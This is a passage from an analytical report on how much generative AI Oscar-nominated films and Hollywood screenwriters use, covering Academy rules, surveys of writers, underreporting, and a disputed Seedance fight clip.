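*Frankenstein* is the nominee most likely to be an exception. Its director, Guillermo del Toro, said in October 2025 that generative AI didn't interest him, and that when asked by email for his position, he had replied, "I'd rather die." He presumably kept generative AI out of everything he controlled. But he was talking only about generative AI, and a director can't easily vouch for every artist at every effects company. Netflix, which made the film, didn't publish its guidance on reporting generative AI until August 2025, the month the film premiered, so even Netflix may not have a full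 record of whether it was used.

| Film | What is on record | Who says so | Kind of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sinners* | REVIZE, used to replace faces | The Ankler | Machine learning, arguably generative |
| *One Battle After Another* | No confirmation; sound and picture tools "likely" | The Ankler | Unknown |
| *Frankenstein* | Director rejects generative AI | Guillermo del Toro | Unknown |
| *Marty Supreme* | Shot mostly on film; AI use open | PetaPixel | Unknown |
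| *Bugonia*, *F1*, *Hamnet*, *The Secret Agent*, *Sentimental Value*, *Train Dreams* | Open | – | Unknown |

"Open" in the table means unsettled. It doesn't mean that anyone has shown the film to be free of AI.

Min said "with some certainty" that all ten nominees had used AI, which is a stronger claim than it sounds. If she was 95% sure about each film, and the films were independent of one another, she should have been only about 60% sure about all ten (0.95^10). To be 95% sure about all ten, she would have needed to be about 99.5% sure about each one. The films aren't independent, because their makers use much the same software and often the same companies, so the true figure is higher than 60%. Even so, she would need either detailed knowledge of ten productions or a definition of AI broad enough to cover almost any film.

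### How the answer depends on the definition

The broadest definition of AI use counts any machine-learning tool used at any point in production. Binns and Thomas (2026) write in *Most mainstream films already use AI* that AI-assisted software handles planning work on most studio features. That doesn't establish that all ten nominees used AI, since *The Secret Agent* is Brazilian, *Sentimental Value* is Norwegian, and both come from outside the big studios. But either film would count if one dialogue editor used a machine-learning program to remove noise. Min is very probably right on this definition, but it is so broad that readers learn almost nothing about how anyone made the films.

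A stricter test would count only AI that changed what the audience saw or heard. *Sinners* would count, as would *One Battle After Another* if Barmack guessed correctly about the dialogue. Several others may well count too.

If only generative AI counts, even *Sinners* is hard to classify. Binns and Thomas distinguish deepfake technology, which manipulates a person's likeness, from generative AI, and by that distinction a face-replacement tool wouldn't qualify. But generative AI as defined earlier includes software that makes new images or sound from examples. A program that learns an actor's face and then draws it onto another body seems to do this, much as Respeecher's software made new Hungarian vowels for *The Brutalist*. It would be odd to count only the voice tool as generative. Barmack doesn't explain how REVIZE produces its faces, so the evidence supports saying only that *Sinners*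 arguably used generative AI.

Neither Min nor Barmack offered evidence that any of the ten films contains a shot that somebody made by typing a prompt.

### The Brutalist and the other 2025 nominees

More was known a year earlier because an editor had discussed his film's use of AI. In January 2025, Adrian Pennington interviewed Dávid Jancsó, the editor of *The Brutalist*, for RedShark News, a site about film and video technology. Jancsó described using AI to clean up some audio and generate some visual content. The audio work adjusted the actors' Hungarian, and the images showed buildings by the film's fictional architect for a sequence at the end. Jancsó said that none of this was new and that AI had only made it faster and cheaper. RedShark News later wrote in *The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences clarifies the use* that it had landed in an Oscars row "rather unwittingly" as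 the trade papers, and then the general press, picked up the interview.

The director, Brady Corbet, replied through the trade site Deadline. He said that Adrien Brody's and Felicity Jones's performances were entirely their own, that the software had refined certain vowels and letters in the Hungarian dialogue only, and that artists had drawn the film's buildings by hand. He allowed one exception, a video in the background of a shot, for which the editing team had made pictures meant to look like poor digital renderings from around 1980. His account and Jancsó's can both be true, but someone who read only Corbet's would think the film used less AI.

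On the day of the ceremony, Katey Rich, The Ankler's awards editor, told PBS that Brody and Jones had agreed to the process and owned the models of their voices (Yang, Boulter and Zahn, *How AI was used in the making of some of this year's Oscar favourites*). This meant nobody could reuse the models to replace them, which is what actors had feared during the 2023 strike. She thought people were confusing a precise tool with the kind of generative AI that might take jobs.

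Brody won Best Actor that night, as the BBC's *AI was enemy No. 1 during Hollywood strikes* noted, and the film also won for its cinematography but lost Best Picture to *Anora*. PetaPixel suggested in March 2026 that the row may be why it lost, and by May the site was calling this a widespread belief. No one can check, since the Academy doesn't publish its vote counts. Brody's win doesn't fit the theory well, because the software had altered his voice, so voters who objected to it had good reason to vote against him too.

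Three other Best Picture nominees that year had also used AI in ways that became public:

- *Emilia Pérez* used Respeecher's software to extend the range of its lead actress's singing voice, with her permission.
- *A Complete Unknown*, in which Timothée Chalamet plays Bob Dylan, used an AI tool to make a stunt double's face look more like his.
- *Dune: Part Two* used machine learning to turn characters' eyes blue, which Binns and Thomas call an enhancement that audiences don't immediately register.

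So at least four of the ten nominees in 2025 had used AI on something that reached the screen or the soundtrack. The number was probably higher, because the Academy didn't require any of them to disclose it. The tools have since become better and cheaper, so probably at least as many of the 2026 nominees used them. This supports Min's claim better than anything she offered, but it falls far short of showing that all ten nominees used AI.

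### The rules when Min spoke

Rich told PBS that people inside the Academy were discussing how productions might disclose their use of AI. Seven weeks later, the Academy published its first rule on AI and chose not to require disclosure. The wording came from its Science and Technology Council and appears in the Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* (2025). Under the rule, generative AI and other digital tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination", and voters should judge the achievement, taking into account how far "a human was at the heart of the creative authorship".

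These two sentences don't fit together very well. If the degree of human authorship matters, a film whose makers left more of the authorship to a machine should do worse, so the tool has harmed its chances. The Academy presumably meant that using a tool is neutral in itself and that voters should consider who made the creative decisions. Voters can do that only if they know what the tools did, and the Academy gave them no way to find out. In the same year it began requiring members to watch every nominated film in a category before voting in the final round, but nobody learned about the software in *The Brutalist* by watching it.

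The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences (2025) issued the full general rules for the March 2026 awards in April 2025. Each entry had to include complete credits, the name of the qualifying cinema, and the dates and times of the screenings. Every credited producer had to sign the form, to ensure that they knew the criteria, the deadlines and who would receive the award. A producer could truthfully provide all of this without mentioning AI, so Min's phrase "don't ask, don't tell" was a fair description of the system.

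Another change that year may help explain the silence that Min called "crickets". The Academy banned public communications, including social media posts and comments, that "disparage the techniques used in" any film. The ban covered Academy members, film companies and anyone directly associated with an eligible film, and the Academy could penalise offenders. The people who were best placed to notice a rival's use of AI, and had most to gain from pointing it out, therefore risked punishment for criticising it publicly. Journalists could still raise the subject, but awards reporters get much of their material from rival campaigns, and the rule probably made that source less useful.

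### The rules of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, nearly seven weeks after the ceremony, the Academy went further. The changes apply to films released in 2026, which compete at the ceremony on 14 March 2027. Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) contains three that concern AI:

- Acting awards are open only to credited roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent".
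- Screenplays must be "human-authored".
- The Academy "reserves the right to request more information" about a film's use of generative AI and its human authorship.

TheWrap's *Oscars Rule Changes Ban AI Actors and Overhaul International Submission Process* called this the Academy's strongest dismissal yet of AI contributions. The obvious target was Tilly Norwood, a synthetic performer. NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* reports that her Instagram account had announced in March, "Can't wait to go to the Oscars!" The Academy told NPR that its rules had always evolved with technologies such as sound, colour and computer graphics, and that AI was no different. Creative Bloq's *Does the Oscars' AI ban really mean anything?* notes that the "neither help nor harm" sentence is still in the rulebook, so film-makers may still use generative AI in effects and other crafts.

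None of the publicly known cases would have turned out differently under the new rules. Brody performed his role and consented to the changes to his accent. Jordan performed both twins. The stunt double and the blue eyes were unrelated to the acting or writing awards. The rules exclude a wholly artificial performer or a screenplay without a human author, and no film with either had been a serious contender for an Oscar.

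Cases between these extremes are harder to judge. The independent film *As Deep as the Grave* uses AI to depict Val Kilmer, who died in 2025. PetaPixel's *The Oscar Must Go to a Human for Performances and Writing* (2026) reports that the Academy wouldn't comment on whether he could be eligible and said it would review such films case by case. Creative Bloq asked how anyone would detect a script that a chatbot drafted and a human then revised. The Academy's announcement doesn't specify how much revision would make such a script human-authored.

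### The "Affidavit of Human Origin"

Some reports describe a much tougher system. According to The Next Web's *The Academy has not banned AI from the Oscars*, producers must sign an "Affidavit of Human Origin", certifying under penalty of disqualification that humans gave the credited performances and wrote the credited screenplays. If this were true, every producer would have to make a formal statement about AI, and a false one would be an outright lie.

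The claim is unconfirmed and looks doubtful. The Academy's announcement doesn't mention an affidavit, although it lists much smaller changes, such as the number of moderators allowed at a screening. TheWrap and NPR don't mention one either. Rottenberg's *Oscars tighten AI rules, emphasizing human authorship*, in the Los Angeles Times, covers the AI provisions in some detail but also doesn't mention an affidavit. The Academy's *Special Rules for the International Feature Film Award* for the same season list what entrants must send, down to the director's photograph, but the list includes neither an affidavit nor a statement about AI.

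That list covers one category, so it doesn't rule out an affidavit in the general entry form, but a misunderstanding seems more likely. Producers had to sign the entry form the year before, for reasons unrelated to AI, and someone may have combined that signature with the new rule on human authorship.

### A dispute in the present season

The first real test came from a film whose makers advertised their use of AI. Generative AI produced every image in *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science-fiction feature by Zack London, known online as Gossip Goblin. Its producer, Edward Saatchi of the AI company Fable Studios, entered it for Best Animated Feature. Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don’t Give Gifts* (2026) pointed out in October that the rules for that award don't mention AI. The rules define an animated film as one whose characters or objects seem alive because someone has created movement for them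 "by any human means". Film-makers must supply information showing that their film qualifies.

In Saatchi's favour, the film credits animation leads and designers. London said that about 31 people had worked 60-hour weeks for a year and that human actors had recorded all the voices, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), which summarised interviews by CBS News and The Hollywood Reporter. The objection is that these people directed and selected the movement while software created it. In November the Academy sided with the critics and left the film off its list of eligible features, which ran to a record 38, according to Cartoon Contender's *2027 Oscars* (2026).

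El Khyat (2026) reports in *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* that Saatchi intended to appeal. The general rules for the previous awards permitted no appeals, but the Academy has reversed this kind of decision before. It rejected Richard Linklater's *Apollo 10½* because some of its animation was based on live footage, but changed its decision after the film-makers objected. Inquisitr still described *Gods Don't Give Gifts* as ineligible when the film opened in Los Angeles on 4 December.

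El Khyat adds that the team also entered the film for directing, adapted screenplay and visual effects, and that the ruling doesn't automatically remove it from those races. The Academy could therefore decide that the images aren't animation and still consider them as visual effects, where AI "neither helps nor harms". Those decisions could be consistent, because the animation rule depends on how the movement was created, and nobody has cited a similar definition for visual effects against the film. A general ban on AI in animation could also disqualify Pixar's *Elemental*, which few people would want. Its makers used a machine-learning method called neural style transfer on the fire characters.

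### Whether the Academy now asks

The May 2026 rules let the Academy ask about AI use, which it did not do before. techyes' *The organization behind the Oscars says that only humans can get acting awards*, a copy of an item from The Verge, says the Academy can request information if "questions arise". Questions are much more likely to arise when someone talks, as Jancsó did, or when the AI is obvious, than when a film's makers keep quiet and its effects look good. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* ran into trouble after its makers had been completely open, under an animation rule that already required them to explain themselves. Neither Inquisitr nor El Khyat reports that the Academy used its new power to request information about the film.

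The Academy has also not promised to share what it learns from producers with the members who are supposed to weigh human authorship, so even a full answer might never reach them. To vote in the final round for visual effects, members must now watch short reels of shots before and after the effects work. The reels help somewhat by showing what changed, but they don't necessarily show which software was used.

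So "don't ask, don't tell" still describes most films fairly well, except those that have an artificial actor or a machine-written script, or that attract suspicion. The Academy could ask about AI use in every film. It already collects a separate form on representation and inclusion from films entered for Best Picture, and it can disqualify an international entry over inaccurate information about the crew's citizenship. A similar form for AI would need a workable definition, and producers would have to find out what their subcontractors had used. The Academy's president, Lynette Howell Taylor, seems to regard the matter as unfinished. According to a Chinese summary by IT Home, she told Variety in October 2026 that copyright, transparency and disclosure were practical problems the Academy had to face when making its AI rules.

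## How many writers and directors use AI, and how many say so

The Academy now requires screenplays to be "human-authored", but in most cases only the writers know whether a chatbot helped. Min claims that they use chatbots and deny it, and she dared her listener to find a screenwriter who doesn't use one. Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks a representative sample of Hollywood screenwriters about this, so the best figures come from writers in other countries and other trades.

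### Surveys of writers

Ormax Media's *The Right Draft 2026* (2026) came out on 18 February 2026, the day Min spoke to Kafka. Ormax, an Indian research firm, and the talent agency Tulsea surveyed 254 screenwriters working in streaming, cinema, television, advertising, games and microdramas (serials in very short episodes). Of these, 41% said they used AI tools at least sometimes.

An older survey found almost the same figure. *Nordic screenwriters seem sceptical towards AI according to the Fund's fresh survey*, from the Nordic film fund Nordisk Film & TV Fond, describes a questionnaire that went to every member of the Nordic writers' guilds as part of the fund's 2024 programme. Just over 40% of those who replied used AI in their work. Anton Breum, the Danish screenwriter who ran the survey, was surprised that so few did.

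The share was higher among writers in general. Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI Writer Survey* (2025), which sponsors helped distribute, covered ghostwriters, corporate writers, novelists and others. According to Self-Publishing Advice, 61% of respondents said they used AI.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordisk Film & TV Fond | 2024 | Over 220 screenwriters in five countries | Using AI tools in their work | Just over 40% |
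| Gotham Ghostwriters | Summer 2025 | 1,190 professional writers and 291 fiction authors | Using AI | 61% |
| Ormax Media | Published February 2026 | 254 Indian screenwriters | Using AI tools at least sometimes | 41% |

If the respondents told the truth, Min's dare is easy to meet. Well over 100 Nordic screenwriters said they did not use AI in their work at all, and most of those who didused it less than once a week. In India, 41% of the writers surveyed said they used AI at least sometimes. For 90% to be users, more than four in five of the rest would have to be hiding their use or using AI only rarely. Some probably do use it rarely, since "at least sometimes" leaves out a writer who uses a chatbot twice a year.

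We can't infer much about Los Angeles in 2026 from these figures. The Nordic figure is two years old, and the same guilds would very likely report more use today. If the Indian writers were a random sample, the margin of error would be about six points. Self-selection is a bigger worry, because a survey about AI may attract people with strong feelings for or against it.

Half of the Indian writers also said producers now expected faster work because they assumed writers were using AI, a pressure Min didn't mention. 68% thought AI had lowered the value of human creativity in producers' eyes, and a majority saw AI being used as a negotiating tool, according to The Hollywood Reporter India's *Indian Screenwriters Sound a Distress Call as New Report Reveals Worsening Pay*. A writer in that position might want a producer to know that no chatbot was involved, to avoid a shorter deadline. Employers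 had asked only a handful of the Nordic writers to use AI.

### Having the app, asking it questions and keeping its words

Min's guess that 98% of writers have ChatGPT may be close to right, but the surveys show that writers use it in very different ways.

The Nordic users most often used AI for brainstorming, translation, research, making images, and writing synopses and pitches. Drafts, dialogue and treatments were among the least common uses. Breum suspects that writers asked for synopses when they already had a script and needed a summary for a financier, which few writers enjoy producing. He compared the chatbot to a personal assistant, "if we all could afford one".

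The Gotham figures suggest that writers in other fields use AI more directly in producing text. Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025) reports that 63% used AI to generate text that they then edited, while 7% used it to generate text for publication. The 63% can't be a share of everyone in the survey, because only 61% used AI at all. If both figures are shares of the AI users, about 38% of all the writers surveyed generated text to edit and about 4% generated text to publish.

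For a screenplay, the first of those groups matters more. Writers, producers and directors rewrite scripts many times, so very little chatbot text would reach the screen unchanged even if a chatbot wrote the whole first draft. "Text that they then edit" could mean a paragraph with two words changed, or a scene in which everything but the location was rewritten. Neither the Nordic nor the Indian figures show how much generated text stays in finished scripts.

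Some screenwriters openly describe using AI this way. 魏 (2026), in *AI 12分钟写完剧本，编剧要失业了？* ("AI finishes a script in 12 minutes: are screenwriters out of a job?"), interviewed Chinese film writers around a screenwriting festival in Hangzhou. Zhang Chiyu, a writer of *The Lychee Road*, said AI was now part of his daily work, and that he could give it an idea and get back an outline, character relationships, scene breakdowns and several versions of the dialogue. He was troubled by material that read smoothly but had no life in it, so he thought a writer's main skill was now judgement. Tang Weihang, another screenwriter, still insists on writing by hand and uses AI to look things up.

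A survey would count both men as AI users, though only Zhang is doing what most people fear. Both gave their names, which suggests that the silence Min describes depends on where a writer works.

Sign-ups for specialist software are another, much weaker measure of how many writers use AI. In December 2026 the makers of Screenburn, an AI screenwriting program, announced that more than 600 writers had joined its trial. Myers (2026), in *AI-AI-GO!*, called this "a mere pittance" beside the 21,000 members of the two branches of the WGA. The trial users equal about 3% of that membership, but they may not all belong to the WGA, and writers who use ChatGPT may see no need for Screenburn.

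### What insiders say in private

Business Insider's *Don't ask, don't tell*, published in August 2025, gives the most detailed case of a creative worker hiding AI use. A documentary producer had used AI to write a treatment, a detailed overview of a planned film, and saved weeks of work. The producer thought this had given the finished film an edge but feared what would happen if the producing partners found out. "It's a quick and short road to getting blackballed," the producer said.

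This is undisclosed use, but it is a lie only if a partner asked and the producer said no. The article drew on five insiders who dreaded being associated with AI. A second producer described "a don't-ask-don't-tell use in Hollywood", the phrase Barmack and Min later applied to the Oscars. The producer added that producers already struggle to show that they add value, and that using AI could make it look as though they don't.

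Five anonymous people can show that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is. Min seems to have relied on Barmack for that. His Ankler column *Run It Through GPT-5* says that within hours of GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025, writers, showrunners and producers were quietly feeding it scripts, pitch decks and coverage (readers' reports on scripts). Within days, he wrote, nearly every such document was getting what people called a "GPT-5 pass". He described showrunners secretly rewriting with the model, and said that some of the new users were people "who vowed to never use AI".

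If that last remark is right, it is the closest anyone has come to describing the lie Min alleged. Someone who publicly swears off AI and then uses it in secret is at least leaving a false impression. But no columnist could have known what was happening to nearly every script in Hollywood within days of a product launch. Barmack also writes for Min's company, so his account and hers aren't independent.

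A "GPT-5 pass" can also mean either that the model rewrites scenes or that it only reads the script and returns a summary and notes. A story from The Ankler that LAist carried estimates that AI can save 30 hours a week at a smallish production company that reads ten scripts a week, though the software still sometimes invents details that aren't in the script. Assistants or executives are often the ones using AI this way, so a writer could truthfully deny using AI on a script that several companies had fed to a chatbot.

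Jack Thorne, who co-created the Netflix drama *Adolescence*, is a more independent witness because he has no AI product to sell. Piwoński (2026), in *Twórca hitu Netflix nie ma wątpliwości* ("The creator of a Netflix hit has no doubts"), reports that Thorne told a meeting of the Writers' Guild of Great Britain in September 2026 that he knew of fellow writers using AI to "cheat". Woodley (2026), in *Writers are facing our moment of enclosure*, records that his speech called on writers to resist what he called their "moment of enclosure". Saying that some of them already used AI can't have helped that cause. However, his claim about some writers is narrower than Min's claim about practically all of them.

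Artists and film-makers also describe secrecy about AI. Sam Tung, a storyboard artist who sits on the Animation Guild's AI committee, told Business Insider that several artists had been asked to take part in "laundering", in which someone makes an image with AI and then asks an artist to recreate it or paint over it. Angelo (2026) reports in *Filmmakers tout AI's use in Hollywood at the other film festival* that Mike Bennion, a British AI film-maker, had been asked to use AI on a Hollywood film that was short of money. Bennion was "sworn to secrecy" about the film's title, and complained of hypocrites who use the technology but won't say how. He would gain from more openness, because AI film-making is his trade.

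### The Duffer brothers' screen

In early 2026, some viewers thought they had evidence that Matt and Ross Duffer, the creators of the Netflix series *Stranger Things*, used AI to write. After the show's finale, which many fans disliked, Netflix released *One Last Adventure*, a documentary about the making of the last season. It shows the writers' room struggling to finish the final script under pressure from Netflix and the production team. Gizmodo's *The 'Stranger Things' Documentary Maker Weighs in on That ChatGPT Controversy* reports that viewers noticed what seemed to be ChatGPT tabs on a computer one of the brothers was using. Some fans decided that this explained the ending.

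The footage doesn't establish that conclusion. Nobody has confirmed that the tabs were ChatGPT, and if they were, the brothers may have been checking a fact or doing something unconnected with the show. The A.V. Club's *Stranger Things doc director offers bizarre non-defense of alleged ChatGPT use* pointed out that using ChatGPT for one thing doesn't mean that AI wrote the series. A bad ending isn't evidence either, since people wrote many bad endings before ChatGPT was released in 2022.

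The documentary's director, Martina Radwan, had spent a year with the production. When The Hollywood Reporter asked whether she had seen the writers use generative AI, she first questioned whether ChatGPT was open at all, then added, "doesn't everybody have it open, to just do quick research?" She didn't understand how anyone could use it to write a story with 19 characters. She said that she had never seen the writers use generative AI unethically, and that she had seen people develop a story in conversation.

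Radwan's evidence suggests that a chatbot didn't write the finale, although someone filming a room can't see everything people type. The word "unethically" also doesn't rule out uses she considered harmless. To her, an open chatbot was as ordinary as a phone on the desk. Her offhand question is more interesting than her evidence because it is close to what Min said a few weeks later, and Radwan was defending the writers.

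### Why a direct question may undercount

People tend to give survey answers that make them look good. A screenwriter who thinks AI use is shameful may tick "no" even on a confidential form, and experiments suggest that people think less of colleagues who use AI. The WGA's contract requires writers to get the company's consent to use AI, so those who used it without consent have another reason not to admit it.

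Research on students suggests that underreporting could be large. In *Underreporting of AI Use* (2025), Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas asked university students about their own AI use and that of other students. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but the students estimated that around 90% of their peers did. If everyone answered accurately, the two numbers should roughly match. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to students' reluctance to admit their own use.

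The gap may overstate the problem, though. Students tend to overestimate how much other students drink, partly because drinkers are more noticeable than people who stay in. They may overestimate AI use for a similar reason, since one classmate who boasts about ChatGPT is more memorable than ten who never mention it. Min's 98% is also an estimate of what other people do, made by someone who hears a lot of talk about AI.

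People may also be more honest with researchers than with their bosses. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had hidden it and had presented AI-generated work as their own. The documentary producer likewise confided in a reporter but not in the partners. If screenwriters behave like this, the surveys may be roughly right about how many use AI, while an employer who asks gets a much lower number.

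### Counting users without asking for confessions

A list experiment could show how many writers deny their AI use. Suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 screenwriters (all figures here are invented) and randomly divides them into two groups of 500. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I wrote in a coffee shop this week" and "I have pitched a series this year". The other group reads the same four statements and a fifth: "I used a chatbot while writing a script this month." Each writer reports only how many statements apply, without saying which.

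Writers shown four statements report that an average of 2.1 apply to them, and those shown five report 2.8. Since the lists were assigned by chance, the harmless statements should apply about equally often in both groups, so the extra 0.7 must come from the fifth statement. Each writer who used a chatbot adds one to their count, so an average increase of 0.7 means that about 70% of them used one. The researcher learns this without knowing whether any particular writer did.

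The estimate is imprecise. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.063. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 58% and 82%.

Suppose the researcher also asks another 500 writers directly whether they used a chatbot, and 30% say yes. The margin of error on that figure is only about four points, so chance can't explain the gap between 30% and 70%. If 70% is the true share, more than half of the users gave a false answer. Even if the true share were 58%, nearly half of them did. This result would support Min's claim much better than anything now available, because it would measure denial as well as use.

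A list experiment of this size would probably miss a smaller gap, for example if 41% of writers admitted using AI and 50% really did. Reducing the margin of error to four percentage points would take about 9,600 writers, nearly half the WGA's membership.

The method also assumes that the fifth statement doesn't change how people count the other four, and that people count honestly. A writer to whom all five apply has to answer "five", which reveals the AI use, so some will say "four" and lower the estimate. Researchers try to prevent this by including a harmless statement that applies to almost nobody. The wording also matters. "Used a chatbot while writing a script" would include someone who asked ChatGPT how a coroner addresses a judge, so a careful researcher would run separate lists for research, for notes and for text that stayed in the script.

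### Why software can't settle it

AI-text detectors are poorly suited to finished screenplays. They look for statistical signs of machine writing, such as how predictable each word is from the words before it, and they work best on long passages that nobody has altered. In a finished screenplay, several people may have rewritten every scene. The scene headings and clipped descriptions follow a formula even when a human writes them, and the dialogue comes in short bursts. Detectors also can't catch a writer who asks ChatGPT for ten ways to end a scene and then writes up one of them, because this leaves no machine-written text in the script.

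Even a fairly good detector would lead to false accusations. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 scripts contain reworked chatbot text, and a detector catches 40 of those but also flags 2% of the other 900. It would flag 58 scripts, 18 of them by mistake, and miss 60 of the 100 that contain chatbot text. Even a correct flag wouldn't show who used the chatbot, since a producer or an executive may have added the text.

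Human readers can go wrong in the same way. According to Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026), some viewers suspected that AI had written a script for Hank Green, who has more than three million YouTube subscribers, because he said "I appreciate the pushback", which sounds like a chatbot. Green replied that he had ad-libbed the line. If that is true, the viewers were wrong about it. But he admitted that he had been using AI to find research papers, which no one could have detected from his words.

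### Writers who say no

Many writers publicly reject AI. Seth Rogen said in May 2026 that anyone whose instinct is to use AI instead of going through the writing process "shouldn't be a writer", according to Screenwriters Utopia's *"Your Instinct Is to Use AI" to Write Scripts* (2026). Paul Downs, co-creator of the comedy *Hacks*, told Wired that taking the struggle out of creative work "makes it not art", and his series devoted an episode to attacking AI. Aaron Sorkin, who wrote *The Social Network*, explained why he thinks AI will fail to reproduce human storytelling in No Film School's *Aaron Sorkin Explains What AI Gets Wrong About Storytelling* (2026).

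These statements can't refute Min's claim by themselves, because a writer who was lying about using AI could say the same things. But her claim can't be tested if every denial counts as evidence for it. Doubting a particular writer should require a reason, and nobody has offered one for Rogen, Downs or Sorkin. Sorkin's comments are also mainly about what AI can do, so a writer could agree with all of them and still use a chatbot to check a date. Writers this successful can hire human assistants, so they need Breum's cheap substitute less.

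Their reasons are also believable. Breum imagined screenwriters telling Silicon Valley that it had automated the part of their work they enjoy most, and people who spent years learning to write dialogue may like writing it.

Others have tried the software and given up. The writer Alex Meenehan told a school newspaper in December 2025 that she had tried to get AI to do her professional work. "If I turned it in, I'd get fired," she said (Batchelor, 2025, *Editors, Writers, and Algorithms*). She found the tools "seductive" because a writer can spend hours with them believing that work is getting done. Meenehan would have to say yes if asked whether she had ever used AI for her writing, but she might well say no if asked whether she uses it now. Newer models may have changed some minds since she made these comments.

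Some people now deny AI use before anyone has produced evidence of it. In September 2026, a month before Marvel's series *VisionQuest* reached Disney+, its showrunner said that the makers had used no generative AI, according to The A.V. Club's *VisionQuest showrunner assures everyone the only AI on the show is fictional* (2026). The question was bound to come up because the series is about an artificial being and Marvel had used an image generator for the titles of *Secret Invasion*. The denial may be true, but a showrunner is no better placed than del Toro to vouch for every effects company.

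### Directors who say yes

Several leading directors are open about working with AI or planning to. In April 2026 Steven Soderbergh said he would use "a lot of AI" in a film he hopes to make about the Spanish-American War. Darren Aronofsky worked with Google's DeepMind in 2025 on short films made with its video generator, Veo, and has started an AI-focused film studio, Primordial Soup. Martin Scorsese became an adviser in June 2026 to Black Forest Labs, which makes his storyboarding software. James Cameron denounced AI in 2023, joined the board of Stability AI a year later, and now wants to use AI to cut the cost of effects-heavy films.

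Four famous people are too few to show how common AI use is, and for all but Soderbergh, who have a role in an AI venture or a partnership with an AI company, talking about AI is part of the role. Catherine Hardwicke, the director of *Twilight*, told Angelo that every director she had talked to in recent months was curious about AI, and that many were already using it for backdrops and previsualisation. Her account doesn't show that all the curious directors use AI, and she was on the jury of an AI film festival, where she was likely to meet directors who were keener on it. Kane Parsons, who made the 2026 hit *Backrooms*, said he would probably make generative AI disappear for good if he could.

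Still, well-known directors say this under their own names, while the documentary producer would not. Fame must be part of the reason, since nobody is going to blacklist Scorsese. The kind of work probably matters too. Directors have always relied on other people to draw storyboards and build backgrounds, so using a machine for these jobs doesn't threaten their claim to have made the film, whereas a screenwriter's claim to a script depends on having written the words. These directors are also talking almost entirely about images, and none has said that a chatbot writes their scripts.

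Verena Puhm, who runs a studio for the AI company Luma, predicted in August 2025 that people would be speaking "much more openly" about their use of AI within six months. Six months later, Min said that everyone was lying about it. Puhm expected the change too soon, but by the autumn of 2026 her prediction looked largely right about directors and much less so about writers in Hollywood.

Documentary makers now have a more routine way to disclose AI use. *Filmmaker Survey* asked them how they used generative AI, what worried them and what they thought people should disclose. Google ran the survey with the Sundance Institute, the International Documentary Association and the Archival Producers Alliance, and Tyner, Kozanecka and colleagues (2025) published early results in June. The answers shaped new questions about AI in the Nonfiction Core Application, a common form for documentary funding.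 The questions are optional, so a producer with an AI-written treatment can leave them blank.

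## What AI companies promised Hollywood and what their tools delivered

Min accused studios and writers of hiding their use of AI, and AI companies of overstating what their products could do. In the best-known cases since 2024, the results did fall well short of the promises. But the most exaggerated claims came from a studio executive and a film-maker who were using the products, while the AI companies mostly made optimistic forecasts and showed off their best results.

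A forecast that turns out wrong is a lie only if the forecaster never believed it. A hand-picked demo video is harder to judge, because the footage is genuine but viewers don't learn how the company made it or how many attempts failed.

### What a film needs from generated video

A video generator turns a written description, often with pictures or existing footage, into a few seconds of video. This may be enough for a social media post, but a production needs much more.

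| What a production needs | Why | Why a short clip can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the shot | The director wants a particular action and camera movement | The maker can keep whatever happens to look good |
| Continuity | Faces, costumes and sets must match across hundreds of shots | A clip has few other shots to match, or none |
| Resolution | A cinema screen shows up flaws | Most people watch on a phone |
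| Editable files | Artists must be able to change one part of a shot | Nobody asks for changes |
| Clear rights | A distributor must be able to sell the film | People post clips without checking |

Effects artists build a shot in layers, such as an actor, an explosion and a sky. To put a generated figure in front of a different sky, they need a matte, which marks the parts of each frame that belong to the figure. An AI video generator normally returns one flat video. If the director likes the figure but not the sky, someone has to cut the figure out or generate the whole shot again, which may change the figure too.

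A low success rate is a smaller obstacle to making a film with an AI video tool than getting the shots to match and revising the many that the director will want to change. If a tool produces a usable shot once in 20 attempts (an invented figure), someone who wants one impressive clip and tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95^50). A film with 1,000 shots would need about 20,000 attempts, but a person could watch them all in about 56 hours if each lasted ten seconds.

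### The Cruise and Pitt fight

In February 2026 a 15-second video of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fighting on a rooftop drew millions of views. Ruairi Robinson, an Irish film-maker, had made it with Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. Deseret News (2026) reported that he said he had used only a "two line prompt". The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, accused ByteDance of infringement.

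Aron Peterson, a software developer who debunks AI claims, didn't believe that two lines were enough. According to Kotaku, he said he found green-screen footage of two stuntmen performing the same fight in ten seconds on Seedance's own website, and he posted a comparison of the two videos. Pajiba quotes him as saying the clip was made with a "bog standard video to video workflow", in which the user supplies existing footage and pictures of the actors, and the software puts the actors' faces on the people in the footage. Landymore treated the question as settled and called the clip "a digital reskin".

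The matching choreography is strong evidence, since two fights are unlikely to share the same moves by chance. Peterson also argued that video generators are bad at handheld camera movement, but this is weaker evidence because he was judging a new model by the faults of older ones. Alternatively, ByteDance may have trained Seedance on the stunt footage, in which case a short prompt might have reproduced the moves. We think Peterson's explanation is more likely.

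Even then, Robinson's statement could be literally true, because someone who uploads a video of a fight and types two lines has written a two-line prompt. But people took him to mean that the software had created the fight, so if Peterson is right, the statement was seriously misleading. Robinson was a user of Seedance, though, and ByteDance had put the stunt footage on its own website, so the clip is poor evidence that ByteDance lied about what the tool could do.

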